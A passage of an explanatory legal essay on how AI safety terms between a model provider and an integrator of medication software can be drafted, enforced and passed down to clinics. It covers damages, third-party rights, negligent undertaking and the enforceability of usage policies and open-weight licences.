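Finally, the companies may disagree about who interprets the term. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, could disagree about who decides what counts as "appropriate safety guardrails" under their agreement. Critics have also disputed what the wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon permits.

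### The four A–B terms as obligations

The table rewrites the invented memorandum's four safety terms for a binding contract. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Pharmacist approval | No direct patient use | Incident reports | Tests before updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The software prepares an order | Anyone sends the model a request | B learns that an order harmed a patient, or would have if staff had not caught it | A or B plans to change the model, its instructions, filters or settings, or 90 days pass without a test |
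| Threshold | No order leaves without a licensed pharmacist's approval | Every request comes from a named staff member's account | B notifies A within 72 hours and sends a full report within 15 days | No dangerous dosing error in 3,000 fixed test orders or 500 new ones |
| Test | B's software matches orders with approvals every night | An auditor checks 200 accounts against staff lists each quarter | An auditor compares B's incident log with clinics' complaints each quarter | B runs both sets and an independent pharmacist grades the answers |
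| Record | Pharmacist's licence number, time, order and model version | Accounts and sign-ins | When B learned of the incident and when it told A | Model identifier, date, answers and grades |
| Who decides disputes | A named pharmacist independent of A and B | A named security auditor | An adjudicator | The same independent pharmacist |
| Consequence | B switches off ordering until it fixes the cause | B closes the account within 24 hours | A may audit B at B's expense, and may suspend service after a second late report in a year | B keeps the old version, or clinics return to manual ordering |

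B's software can enforce the pharmacist term whatever the model produces. The update term depends on the model's behaviour, so checking it requires a sample and a grader. B should not write the test orders alone, since it could choose easy ones.

The 72-hour limit for incidents matches a deadline in EU data protection law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises buyers to set a supplier's notice period to fit the buyer's own deadline for reporting to a regulator. If A had to report an incident to a regulator within 72 hours of when it happened, B would have to notify A much sooner.

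### Making the terms work after signature

An audit right lets A check B's records directly instead of relying on B's summaries. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) suggests tracking the gap between the performance that vendors report and what independent testers can reproduce. A and B could agree on one audit a year, with another after a serious incident or major update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the second kind "event-triggered reviews". B also needs information from A. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) found that companies building on another company's model can struggle to get the technical evidence they need for legal compliance, even though Article 25 of the EU AI Act generally requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

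Change control governs updates. Chishti and colleagues propose a "compatibility gate", which blocks an update until it meets thresholds the deploying company sets. Their example for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on complex database tasks, perfect formatting and no security violations. A gate works only if the old model remains available while B tests the new one. A would therefore have to promise, say, 60 days' notice of each update and access to the old version throughout. Without this promise, B might have to choose between an untested model and no model.

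The incident clause shows why flow-down matters. B's 72 hours begin when B learns of an incident, so a clinic that reports late, or never, delays the whole process. B's contracts with its clinics should require them to report incidents to B within a day, keep the approval screen switched on and let auditors see the relevant records. A should ask B to include and enforce those terms.

A suspension clause lets A stop the service before a dispute is resolved. The clause should state what evidence A needs, how much notice A must give and when A must restore access. In a clinic, an abrupt suspension could delay treatment, so B should keep a manual ordering process ready.

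### Comparison with published model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary template for public bodies. Suppliers must test a system before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", keep logs and correct failures immediately. Staff must be able to override the system and stop it. The buyer supplies the thresholds, and the annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

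The Commission's audit terms are more developed than A and B's. A buyer may audit once a year or in relation to a "substantial modification", and sets a reasonable deadline for the supplier to fix any defects. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. But an update counts as a substantial modification only if the supplier's initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A supplier could therefore argue that the clause doesn't cover a routine model update, whereas the A–B version requires a test before every update. The template also places most duties on the supplier of the finished system, so it would suit B's contracts with public clinics better than A's contract with B.

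Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticises the 2025 revision of the clauses as minor and its official commentary as little help in putting them into practice. Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* is more positive and reports that the clauses are becoming a source of good practice for private contracts.

The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) offers separate English-law wording for suppliers and customers. Under the supplier's version, the supplier may update the system without notice. Under the customer's version, updates must not reduce performance, and the supplier must keep earlier versions of the system so that the customer can go back to them. Both provide for a "circuit-breaker" to stop the system. The supplier's version lets the supplier use it whenever it reasonably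 thinks this necessary, without compensating the customer, while the customer's version lets the customer order a stop.

A could improve its contract with B by adapting one of the Society's clauses to cover B's approval logs. Under that clause, if a supplier fails to keep the required records, a court presumes that the missing information would have proved the customer's point, unless the supplier shows otherwise. The customer must still prove that the breach caused its loss, but B would gain nothing by losing the logs.

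The Society also proposes its own adjudication scheme, which uses a panel of specialists and takes three months. That is quick for a contract dispute but too slow for deciding whether an update due the next day is safe, so the A–B table gives that decision to a named pharmacist. The Society warns that "responsible" and "ethical" use are inherently uncertain terms and suggests describing the required human oversight in a schedule, although its own schedules are blank, as is the Commission's accuracy annex.

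### What precision costs

Filling in those blanks takes time and bargaining power. If a pharmacist takes a minute to grade each of 3,000 answers, one round of tests takes 50 hours, not counting the 500 new cases. A provider with thousands of customers may refuse to negotiate individual tests with a company that pays it $2 million a year. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) encourages lawyers to negotiate AI terms that look standard, but acknowledges that some buyers lack the bargaining power to do so.

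Precise terms can also block improvements. A model that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 orders is ten times safer than the limit of one in 1,000, yet it would fail the error-free test on 3,000 orders about a quarter of the time. B might then have to keep an older and worse model. Allowing a retest would mean fewer safe models fail, but it would also give unsafe models a second chance to pass. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and describe calibrating them as an open problem.

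A product can also pass every test and still be unsafe. The 3,000 orders may include few children or patients with kidney disease, and a test of doses may miss dangerous combinations of drugs. A pharmacist who approves 300 orders an hour satisfies the approval clause, although 12 seconds is little time to check a prescription. B could add known errors to the queue, block them from reaching patients, and count how many the pharmacists catch. A and B could also keep a general duty of reasonable care alongside the numbers, as the Society for Computers & Law recommends for general obligations. B then could not defend an obvious danger by pointing to a passed test.

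## Who can sue over a breach, and for what?

Suppose A and B's safety terms are precise and legally binding, and B removes the approval screen anyway. The software sends an order with the wrong dose, no pharmacist sees it, and a patient suffers an injury that will cost $5 million in care and lost earnings. The patient has no contract with B, and A, which does have one, has lost very little.

The patient may be able to sue B or the clinic for negligence, or under product liability law, without relying on the A–B contract. A contract claim would be simpler in one respect. Because B promised that a pharmacist would approve each order, the patient would have to prove only that no pharmacist approved this one, not that B was careless.

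### The patient's claim

Privity normally prevents the patient from making that claim. American law makes an exception for an intended beneficiary, someone outside the contract whom the parties meant to give a right to performance. Nearly every safety term benefits somebody outside the contract, so benefiting from the term is not enough. The patient needs evidence that A and B wanted patients to be able to enforce it, and "A pharmacist approves each order" does not mention patients.

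The best-known test of this exception for a safety code is the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009). In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote a code of conduct, "Standards for Suppliers", and put it into its supply contracts with foreign factories. The code required the factories to follow local law and industry standards on pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. According to Kenny's *Code or Contract*, workers from China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in Los Angeles in September 2005. They alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often broke the code, that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that its low prices and short deadlines forced factories to violate the code.

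The judges dismissed the claims before trial, even though they assumed that the allegations were true. The workers had relied on a sentence saying that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor the code. The Ninth Circuit held that this sentence gave Wal-Mart a right to inspect, not a duty. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", in a paragraph that set out consequences for suppliers that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect.

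The workers also argued that they were beneficiaries of the factories' promises to treat them properly. The court held that they could not sue Wal-Mart over those promises, because Wal-Mart had received them, not made them. It rejected the remaining theories as well, finding that Wal-Mart was not the workers' employer because it set prices and deadlines but did not direct their daily work. It also found that Wal-Mart owed them no duty of care and that its connection with them was too remote for them to claim its profits.

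The patient has one advantage over the workers, because B itself made the promise about pharmacists. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the workers could have enforced the code against the factories. The patient would have a much weaker claim against A. If the contract merely allows A to audit B, the patient cannot complain that A never did so. Littler, an employment law firm, reads the decision as leaving room for similar claims in other circumstances. A clause under which A "must inspect B's records every quarter for the protection of patients" might support such a claim.

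England changed its rule with the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, which lets a person outside a contract enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it or if the term "purports to confer a benefit" on that person. The contract must identify the person by name, class or description. According to the explanatory notes by the Lord Chancellor's Department, the person need not exist when the parties sign, so "patients of B's clinics" would cover a child born the following year. As written, the pharmacist term doesn't identify anyone who could use the Act.

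A patient who qualifies can ask for any remedy a party could. But the patient is subject to the contract's conditions, such as a requirement to arbitrate, and B can usually raise any defence it would have had against A. Once the patient has accepted the term or relied on it, A and B generally cannot cancel it without the patient's consent, unless the contract allows it.

The parties can exclude these third-party rights in one sentence, because the Act gives no right under the benefit test if the contract shows that they did not intend one. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard Services Agreement rules out any intended third-party beneficiaries and any third-party right to sue. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such clause. Both companies choose Irish law for British customers and Californian law for American ones, so the English Act would not normally apply to either contract. It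 would apply to a contract that A and B negotiated under English law.

### The provider's own loss

A can sue B without any of these difficulties, but expectation damages would only put A in the position it would have been in if B had performed. A received $2 million that year, the same amount it would have received if B had kept the approval screen. A pharmacist's approval earns A nothing, unlike the drug licence that PharmAthene lost.

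A could claim for other customers it lost because of the accident, but it would have to prove which customers left and why, and its own contract may rule out the claim. Anthropic's terms bar both sides from recovering lost profits, revenue or goodwill. OpenAI's terms also exclude lost profits, except where the customer has broken the agreement's restrictions, which include a ban on using the service against OpenAI's policies. A generally cannot claim the patient's $5 million either, because A did not suffer that loss. English law lets one party recover for another's loss only in narrow cases. Where it does, the 1999 Act reduces any award to the third party so that the defendant does not pay twice.

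If the patient sues A and wins, A has a loss of its own, which many contracts cover through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's liability to outsiders. Anthropic's customers must defend the company, and pay any judgment against it, when an outsider's claim relates to use that breaks its usage policy, its service-specific terms or certain restrictions in the main contract. OpenAI's indemnity is wider and covers outsiders' claims related to the customer's own application, whether or not the customer broke a rule. A company using Anthropic's wording would need to put the pharmacist term into one of the listed documents, because the indemnity would not automatically cover a breach of a separate safety schedule.

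### Agreed damages and the penalty rule

A and B can avoid arguments about loss by fixing a sum in advance, which courts will enforce unless it amounts to a penalty. The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), which decided two appeals together. In one, Makdessi had sold some of his shares to Cavendish and promised not to compete. Litigation Letter's *Supreme Court curtails doctrine of penalty clauses* explains that if he broke that promise, Cavendish could withhold the payments still due and buy the rest of his shares at net asset value. The other appeal concerned an £85 parking charge. The law firm CMS reports that the court upheld the clauses in both cases.

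The court asks whether the clause imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the innocent party in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. The judges relied on a 1915 case in which Dunlop, the tyre maker, had a contract charging a trader £5 for each tyre sold in breach of its price rules. One tyre sold below the set price cost Dunlop very little, but undercutting threatened its whole distribution system. A could similarly argue that a single unchecked order threatens trust in its model among all its customers. A would also benefit from a strong presumption that well-advised companies of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate, though the presumption would be weaker if A had imposed the sum on a small customer.

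American courts also refuse to enforce penalties. Under section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the agreed sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. This test ties the sum more closely to loss than the English test does, which is a problem for a provider that loses almost nothing. A's best argument is that damage to its reputation is real but very hard to measure.

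If an English court finds that a clause is a penalty, it ignores the clause rather than reducing the sum to a fair figure. The claimant is left with ordinary damages, so a provider that sets the sum too high may end up with close to nothing. French judges can reduce an excessive sum.

The penalty rule applies only to payments triggered by a breach. If, instead of requiring approval, the contract charged B $50,000 for each order sent without it, an English court might treat the charge as a price and not apply the rule, although judges look at a clause's substance as well as its form. But B would then be entitled to skip the pharmacist's approval whenever it was willing to pay, which A presumably does not want.

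### The A–B dispute in numbers

The calculation below uses these assumptions:

- The pharmacist term binds B, and a pharmacist would have caught the error.
- The patient's loss is $5 million, and the patient has not sued A.
- B keeps paying A $2 million a year.
- A spends $20,000 investigating and can prove no other loss.
- Each order sent without approval is a separate breach.
- Agreed damages replace ordinary damages, and the cap of one year's fees applies to both.

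| Contract terms | A recovers after one unapproved order | A recovers after 1,000 unapproved orders |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed damages, with or without a cap | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $50,000 per breach, no cap | $50,000 | $50 million, or $20,000 if the clause is a penalty |
| $50,000 per breach, capped at one year's fees | $50,000 | $2 million, or $20,000 if the clause is a penalty |

With no agreed damages, A recovers 0.4% of what the patient lost. The cap makes no difference because A's loss is far below it. Even the $20,000 is doubtful under a contract like Anthropic's, which excludes "incidental" damages, a category that can include the cost of responding to a breach. With agreed damages, A recovers 1% of the patient's loss after a single order. In every row, the money goes to A, not the patient.

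B removed the screen for more than one order, so the right-hand column is more realistic. Forty breaches at $50,000 each reach the $2 million cap. If B's clinics send 300 orders an hour, B reaches the cap in eight minutes and pays no further damages for leaving the screen off. Without the cap, damages for 1,000 orders would be 25 times what B pays A in a year, and a judge might well call that a penalty. A sum for each day that B operates without the screen would be easier to defend and would still give B a reason to turn it back on.

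The cap matters more if the patient sues A and wins the full $5 million. If a court accepted this as a recoverable loss and the contract had no agreed damages, a cap of one year's fees would limit A's claim to $2 million and leave A to bear the other $3 million. An indemnity outside the cap would make B responsible for the whole sum. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts limit liability to 12 months' fees and exempt indemnities from the limit. OpenAI also exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which might include deliberately switching off a safety check. The contract should say that any agreed damages do not replace the indemnity. The indemnity protects A only if B can pay, so A may want B to carry insurance.

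### Stopping the breach

Because damages would achieve so little, A may prefer a court order. An order for specific performance requires a party to do what it promised, and an injunction usually requires it to stop doing something. English courts ordinarily refuse specific performance when damages would be adequate, and the UK Supreme Court explained that the claimant needs a legitimate interest beyond financial compensation. A's tiny financial loss helps its case, because $20,000 in damages would not give A what it bargained for. American judges also consider whether the claimant faces irreparable harm and whether an order would serve the public interest, so the danger to other patients would support A's request.

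A court order forbidding B to send unapproved orders is fairly easy to write and check. A court order to employ enough pharmacists and supervise them properly would be harder, because the court might have to keep returning to the dispute. Either court order would come too late for the injured patient, unless A had discovered the missing screen before the accident.

A can also end the contract. Under both published contracts, a party has 30 days after notice to fix a material breach. B could therefore restore the screen on the 29th day, keep its supply, and remove the screen again later. Anthropic can avoid that problem by ending its contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. But termination would cost A $2 million a year, 40 times the agreed damages for one breach. A provider therefore has a financial reason to overlook a breach by a customer that pays on time, although it can suspend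 access temporarily instead of ending the contract.

Most disputes under these contracts would go to a single arbitrator rather than a judge. Anthropic's contract requires 45 days of informal talks first, and OpenAI's requires 60. Both still allow courts to issue at least some urgent orders, including, under OpenAI's contract, orders to stop misuse of its service. Neither contract expressly makes the arbitration confidential, but arbitration hearings are normally private, and the general confidentiality clauses may cover the documents the companies exchange. B's other clinics might therefore never learn that the screen had been missing. A and B could agree that either may tell regulators and affected clinics about a safety breach, whatever else they keep private.

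### Promises that others relied on

If the memorandum is not a contract, American law may still protect someone who relied on it. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, set out in section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a court can enforce a promise without consideration if the person making it should have expected others to act on it, somebody did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy, for example to the money the claimant spent. In England, promissory estoppel is normally only a defence, so A could not base a claim on it.

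Suppose A removed its own filter for dangerous doses because B had promised pharmacist approval. A relied on the promise, but its only loss may be the cost of putting the filter back. A clinic that read the memorandum and dismissed its own pharmacist would have a better claim, because section 90 can also protect third parties. The patient probably never heard of the memorandum and so did not rely on it.

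A statement that the memorandum is not legally binding weakens all these claims. B would argue that it was unreasonable to change a safety system in reliance on a promise B had expressly declined to be bound by. A vague term also weakens the claims, because nobody can reasonably rely on a promise of "appropriate testing". A memorandum could support promissory estoppel if it contained a definite promise and no such disclaimer, and if B knew what A or the clinics would do in response.

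### Carelessness in a safety task

The patient's best chance of using the memorandum may lie in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a companion to the contracts summary, deals with a company that takes on a protective task for somebody else and performs it carelessly. The California Supreme Court's *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998) lists what an injured outsider must prove:

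1. The company undertook, for payment or for free, to provide a service to someone else.
2. It should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect outsiders.
3. It failed to use reasonable care.
4. That failure caused the outsider physical harm.
5. The failure increased the risk of harm, or the company had taken over a duty that its client owed to the outsider, or the client or the outsider relied on the company's work.

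The claim does not require a contract, so calling the memorandum non-binding does not defeat it. It can also arise from a contract. According to a Connecticut opinion published by Leagle, the section covers a party who injures someone outside the contract by carelessly performing a contractual task. Delaware's Supreme Court has also adopted the section, according to a later ruling by the Delaware Courts.

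In *Artiglio*, people with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which owned half of the manufacturer, Dow Corning. Dow Chemical had researched the safety of silicones for Dow Corning since the 1940s. A 1956 study, in which a Dow Chemical scientist took part, found that a compound later used in implants spread through the bodies of dogs that had swallowed it. Dow Corning did not start selling implants until 1964, and by then its medical division had its own toxicity experts. The California Supreme Court agreed that Dow Chemical had undertaken the research, but held that the company could not have foreseen that careless research would put implant patients at risk.

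A provider that tests a general-purpose model before anyone has thought of medication software is in a similar position to Dow Chemical. But if A agrees to test how the model calculates doses for B's clinics, it can hardly argue later that an injury from a wrong dose was unforeseeable. A right to audit B is safer for A than a promise to test. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* the workers also argued negligent undertaking, and the Ninth Circuit held that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to cancel contracts, so its voluntary inspections created no duty to protect anyone. In 2010 the Kansas courts likewise rejected a claim by a contractor's workers because the company that hired the contractor had never assumed an obligation towards them.

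For B, the difficulty is that stating a plan is different from acting on it. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), decided by the Illinois Supreme Court, two parents had told their son that they would not tolerate drinking at his party and would monitor it. According to the complaint, they saw teenagers drinking and did nothing to stop them. An 18-year-old guest drove away and died in a crash. The court dismissed his mother's claim because the parents had taken no real step towards preventing the drinking and had told only their son about their plan, so no guest had relied on it.

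If B signed the memorandum and never built an approval screen, the patient's claim would probably fail for the same reasons. The claim would be much stronger if B ran the screen for six months, the clinics stopped their own checks because of it, and B then switched it off without telling them. Someone who starts to help for free may normally stop, but not if stopping leaves the other person worse off than before. The patient could also argue that the clinics' reliance satisfies the fifth requirement, even if the patient had never heard of the screen.

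Such liability may discourage companies from promising anything. The Illinois Supreme Court worried about deterring volunteers and, in effect, "punishing people for thinking out loud". A cautious lawyer could tell B to delete the pharmacist term from the memorandum and A to leave all testing to B. This objection is persuasive for a bare statement of intent, for which section 324A mostly imposes no liability anyway. It is weaker once B has started the task and clinics have given up their own precautions, because B could still avoid liability by warning them before stopping.

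In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a different expansion of negligence law. Courts would provide redress for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would, and they would borrow a doctrine about malfunctions from product liability. Because this liability would depend on how the model behaved, a company could not avoid it simply by promising less.

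## Do licences and usage policies bind downstream users?

Even if the memorandum between A and B has no legal force, A may have a similar pharmacist rule in its usage policy. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote two policies from that year with rules close to this one. Anthropic required a qualified professional to review advice in high-risk fields that directly affected people before anyone acted on it or passed it on. OpenAI banned tailored medical advice without a professional's review. B would accept such a rule along with the supply contract. It is less clear whether the rule binds B's clinics, or someone who downloads an open-weight model and never deals with its developer.

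### How a usage policy becomes part of a contract

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) explains that developers make their policies binding by including them in their terms of service or in a copyright licence. A model card, the information sheet that accompanies a model, may list unsuitable uses. But contracts and licences rarely refer to model cards, so a user who ignores a card usually breaches neither the contract nor the licence.

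A company can accept these documents by signing, by clicking a button or, under many standard terms, by starting to use the service. American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept. They are more sceptical of terms behind a link that the user had no reason to notice, but Henderson and Lemley consider the notice requirement easy to meet. In 2024 a court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected public Facebook and Instagram data, because the company could do so without logging in. An integrator like B has an account and pays invoices, so it could hardly argue that it never agreed to the terms.

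The main contract can incorporate more than the published usage policy. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, one version of its standard contract, incorporate the usage policies and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing", so a customer that signs may be accepting rules that OpenAI has not yet written.

Even a separately negotiated safety clause may be overridden. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the service terms prevail over the customer's main agreement if the two conflict. If A used the same wording, a later edit to its service terms could override a pharmacist clause that both companies had signed. A and B could prevent this by stating that their safety clauses take priority over A's standard documents.

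### How the policy reaches the integrator's customers

A has to reach the clinics through B. Anthropic's commercial terms in May 2024, like its older Bedrock terms, required customers only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied. The newer wording applies the usage policy to both customers and their users, and drops the reference to effort. The same wording appears in Anthropic's *K12 Terms* for schools and in its terms for sales through the government reseller Carahsoft.

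The difference could matter if a clinic let patients use B's software directly. Under the 2024 wording, B could defend itself by showing that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent this. Under the newer wording, A could argue that the clinic's use was outside the contract regardless of B's efforts.

OpenAI makes the customer's responsibility more explicit. The customer must not "permit" end users to violate OpenAI's policies and is responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through its application. OpenAI uses the same clauses for sales through Carahsoft. xAI's customer agreement also makes a customer responsible for what its permitted users do in the customer's accounts.

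These clauses give the provider a claim against the integrator but not against the clinic. To pass the risk on, B needs a matching promise in its own customer contracts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements in which the software company's customer agrees "to be bound by the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. This is an easy way to write a flow-down clause, but not a very good one, because the customer accepts future changes it has not seen, in a document written for companies that buy from Anthropic directly. A clinic would struggle to tell which duties apply to its nurses.

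The clause also does not settle whether Anthropic could sue that customer. The customer made its promise to the software company, so Anthropic would have to show that it was an intended beneficiary of that promise. If the software company never enforces the clause, Anthropic's practical remedy is still against the software company.

A customer who buys access to a model through a cloud company may still contract directly with the model's developer. Anthropic's older Bedrock terms were between Anthropic and the customer, even though Amazon runs the service (Anthropic, 2024). They took effect when the customer first consented electronically or first used the service, whichever came earlier. An integrator's own customers were not parties to that contract.

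### What the policies prohibited in 2024

The most detailed count of what usage policies contain dates from April 2024, when Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. Together, the policies contained 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's listed 69, Cohere's and OpenAI's 46 each, and the start-up Reka's 15.

Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 banned harassment or abuse. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only eight explicitly mentioned medical advice, and seven mentioned weapons. The other developers may still have banned such uses, because Klyman counted a restriction only where the wording was nearly identical, and a general ban on illegal or harmful activity could cover many of the same cases. But the variety is a practical problem for an integrator.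 If B switched providers, its medication software could break the new provider's policy even though the first provider allowed it.

Klyman also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. It was unclear how much their private contracts with cloud companies and other distributors changed the published rules.

### The argument that many AI terms are unenforceable

Henderson and Lemley argue that many of these terms would fail in an American court. Their first argument is that a licence has little force if the licensor owns nothing. A developer probably has no copyright in a model's outputs, because American copyright law requires a human author. Most developers also disclaim any rights in the outputs or assign them to the user.

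Henderson and Lemley also doubt that copyright protects a model's weights (its trained parameters). An automated process sets these billions of numbers without a person choosing each one, and copyright does not protect a purely functional procedure. Copyright does protect a program's machine code, which is also just numbers, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it translates something a programmer wrote. The developer may well own the small program that runs the model, but a user can replace that program with another.

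Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which in the United States is a matter of state law. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state claims that are equivalent to copyright, and the federal appeals courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came in the box with a database, because it did not regard a simple two-party contract as equivalent to copyright. The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022, after Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was preempted because it sought to control copying.

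In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued over the collection and sale of its users' public posts. Judge Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held that X was using contract and tort law to build a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. If other courts follow him, federal copyright law could preempt a wide range of standard contract terms.

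All these disputes were about copying. A ban on using a model's outputs to train a competitor looks much like the claim Genius lost, and Henderson and Lemley expect such bans to fare worst. They expect safety restrictions to fare better, especially specific ones that have little to do with copying. The pharmacist rule is a good example, because it governs what happens before an order leaves the clinic and does not restrict who may reproduce the text. Alsup also distinguished X's mass-market terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", which fairly describes a negotiated agreement between A and B.

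Licence terms may also be unenforceable because they restrict competition or because the user is not a party to the contract. Under the doctrine of copyright misuse, a court will not enforce a copyright that its owner is using to control something the copyright does not cover. The leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), involved a software licence with a 99-year ban on competing. Antitrust law may also invalidate conditions that exclude competitors. Under the rule of privity, the contract does not bind someone who later receives the model or its output. Anti-hacking law is unlikely to restrict these recipients either, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer system do not commit the federal offence merely by misusing what they find there.

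The table applies each step to a pharmacist rule, first in a signed contract between A and B and then in the licence of an open-weight model.

| Step in the argument | Signed contract between A and B | Open-weight licence |
|---|---|---|
| No copyright in the weights or outputs | Matters little, because B made a promise and depends on A for access | Serious, because a user may not need the developer's permission at all |
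| No valid agreement | B's signature settles it | A click on the official download page probably suffices, but a copy from elsewhere may require no click |
| Federal preemption | Unlikely, since the companies negotiated the rule and it does not concern copying | Uncertain, since the licence is a standard form offered to the public, though the rule still does not concern copying |
| No contract with later recipients | The clinics are bound only by their contracts with B | Anyone who gets the model from another user may be free of the rule |
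| Copyright misuse and antitrust | No obstacle, unless A also restricts competition | No obstacle, with the same exception |

The argument therefore does little to weaken a signed contract between two companies, and Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may be enforceable where the user actually entered into an agreement. It weakens open-weight licences much more. Part of the argument is also specific to American law. Preemption protects federal law from state law, so it should not affect a claim under Irish law, which governs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's British contracts.

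### Conditions and promises

If a developer does own copyright in its model, its rights depend on whether the user broke a condition of the licence or only a promise in it. The developer can sue for breach of contract over a broken promise, but its loss from a broken safety promise is usually small. Breaking a condition can end the user's permission to copy the model. The developer can then sue for copyright infringement, which offers stronger remedies and can reach people who never agreed to the licence.

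*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) was about software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen's open-source project let anyone copy and modify its files, provided that they credited the source and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial judge treated these requirements as promises and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit held that they were enforceable conditions, so breaking them could infringe copyright, and sent the case back for the judge to reconsider.

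Two years later, *MDY v. Blizzard* limited what an owner can achieve this way. Blizzard, which makes the online game *World of Warcraft*, banned players from using bots, programs that play the game automatically, and MDY sold one. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used the bot broke their contracts with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. An infringement claim requires a link between the broken term and one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and the ban on bots had no such link. Without this requirement, software owners could turn any conduct they disliked into copyright infringement.

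The pharmacist rule looks more like Blizzard's ban on bots than Jacobsen's attribution requirement. A could label it a condition, but a court following *MDY* would probably still treat it as a promise, because approving a prescription has nothing to do with copying a model. A duty to include the licence with every copy of the model is closer to *Jacobsen*, since it governs distribution. An open-weight developer might therefore have a better copyright claim against someone who republishes its model without the safety restrictions than against someone who ignores them. Even that claim requires copyright in the weights, which people did not write, unlike the files in Jacobsen's project.

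### Use restrictions in open-weight licences

Some developers publish their weights under a responsible-AI licence, which lets anyone use the model except for specific purposes it forbids. One licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, prohibits using it to give medical advice. Other developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, write their own licences and include a usage policy.

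Most of the popular open-weight models have no use restrictions in their licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, in January 2026. Only 106, or 21.2%, referred to a usage policy. Of the 500, 17.8% had use restrictions in a custom licence, and another 3.4%, Google's Gemma models, had a separate policy. A further 61.4% had a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allows almost any use.

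A developer can also undermine its own policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the model cards do not mention it and most of the models are released under an Apache licence. A user accused of breaking the policy could argue that the licence allowed the use. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often prevail. They propose that developers publish standard safety information, adopt standard usage policies and write those policies into licences designed for open-weight models.

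This would fix the conflict between documents and make it harder for users to claim they had no notice of the policy. It would not create copyright in the weights. Chae and colleagues themselves doubt that such copyright exists, although no court has settled the point. It also would not show developers what people do with the model after downloading it.

Restrictive licences appear to be becoming more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with open-use licences make up a shrinking share of Hugging Face downloads, and that models with usage policies have mostly replaced them. The January 2026 figures are compatible with that trend, but they count models rather than downloads and cover a single day.

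### Do the restrictions survive modification and republication?

Licences tend to become looser as people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. A copyleft licence requires people who share modified versions to use the same terms. The drift surprised the researchers because anyone who modifies a model would normally have to respect the original restrictions.

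Developers drop licence restrictions much more often when they build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of Hugging Face models with those of software projects that use them on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 128,568 of the 362,424 pairings of a model and a project (35.5%), the project's licence conflicted with the model's. Only 0.4% of projects using a model with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence. Projects that used such a model but had a permissive licence accounted for 84.9% of the conflicts.

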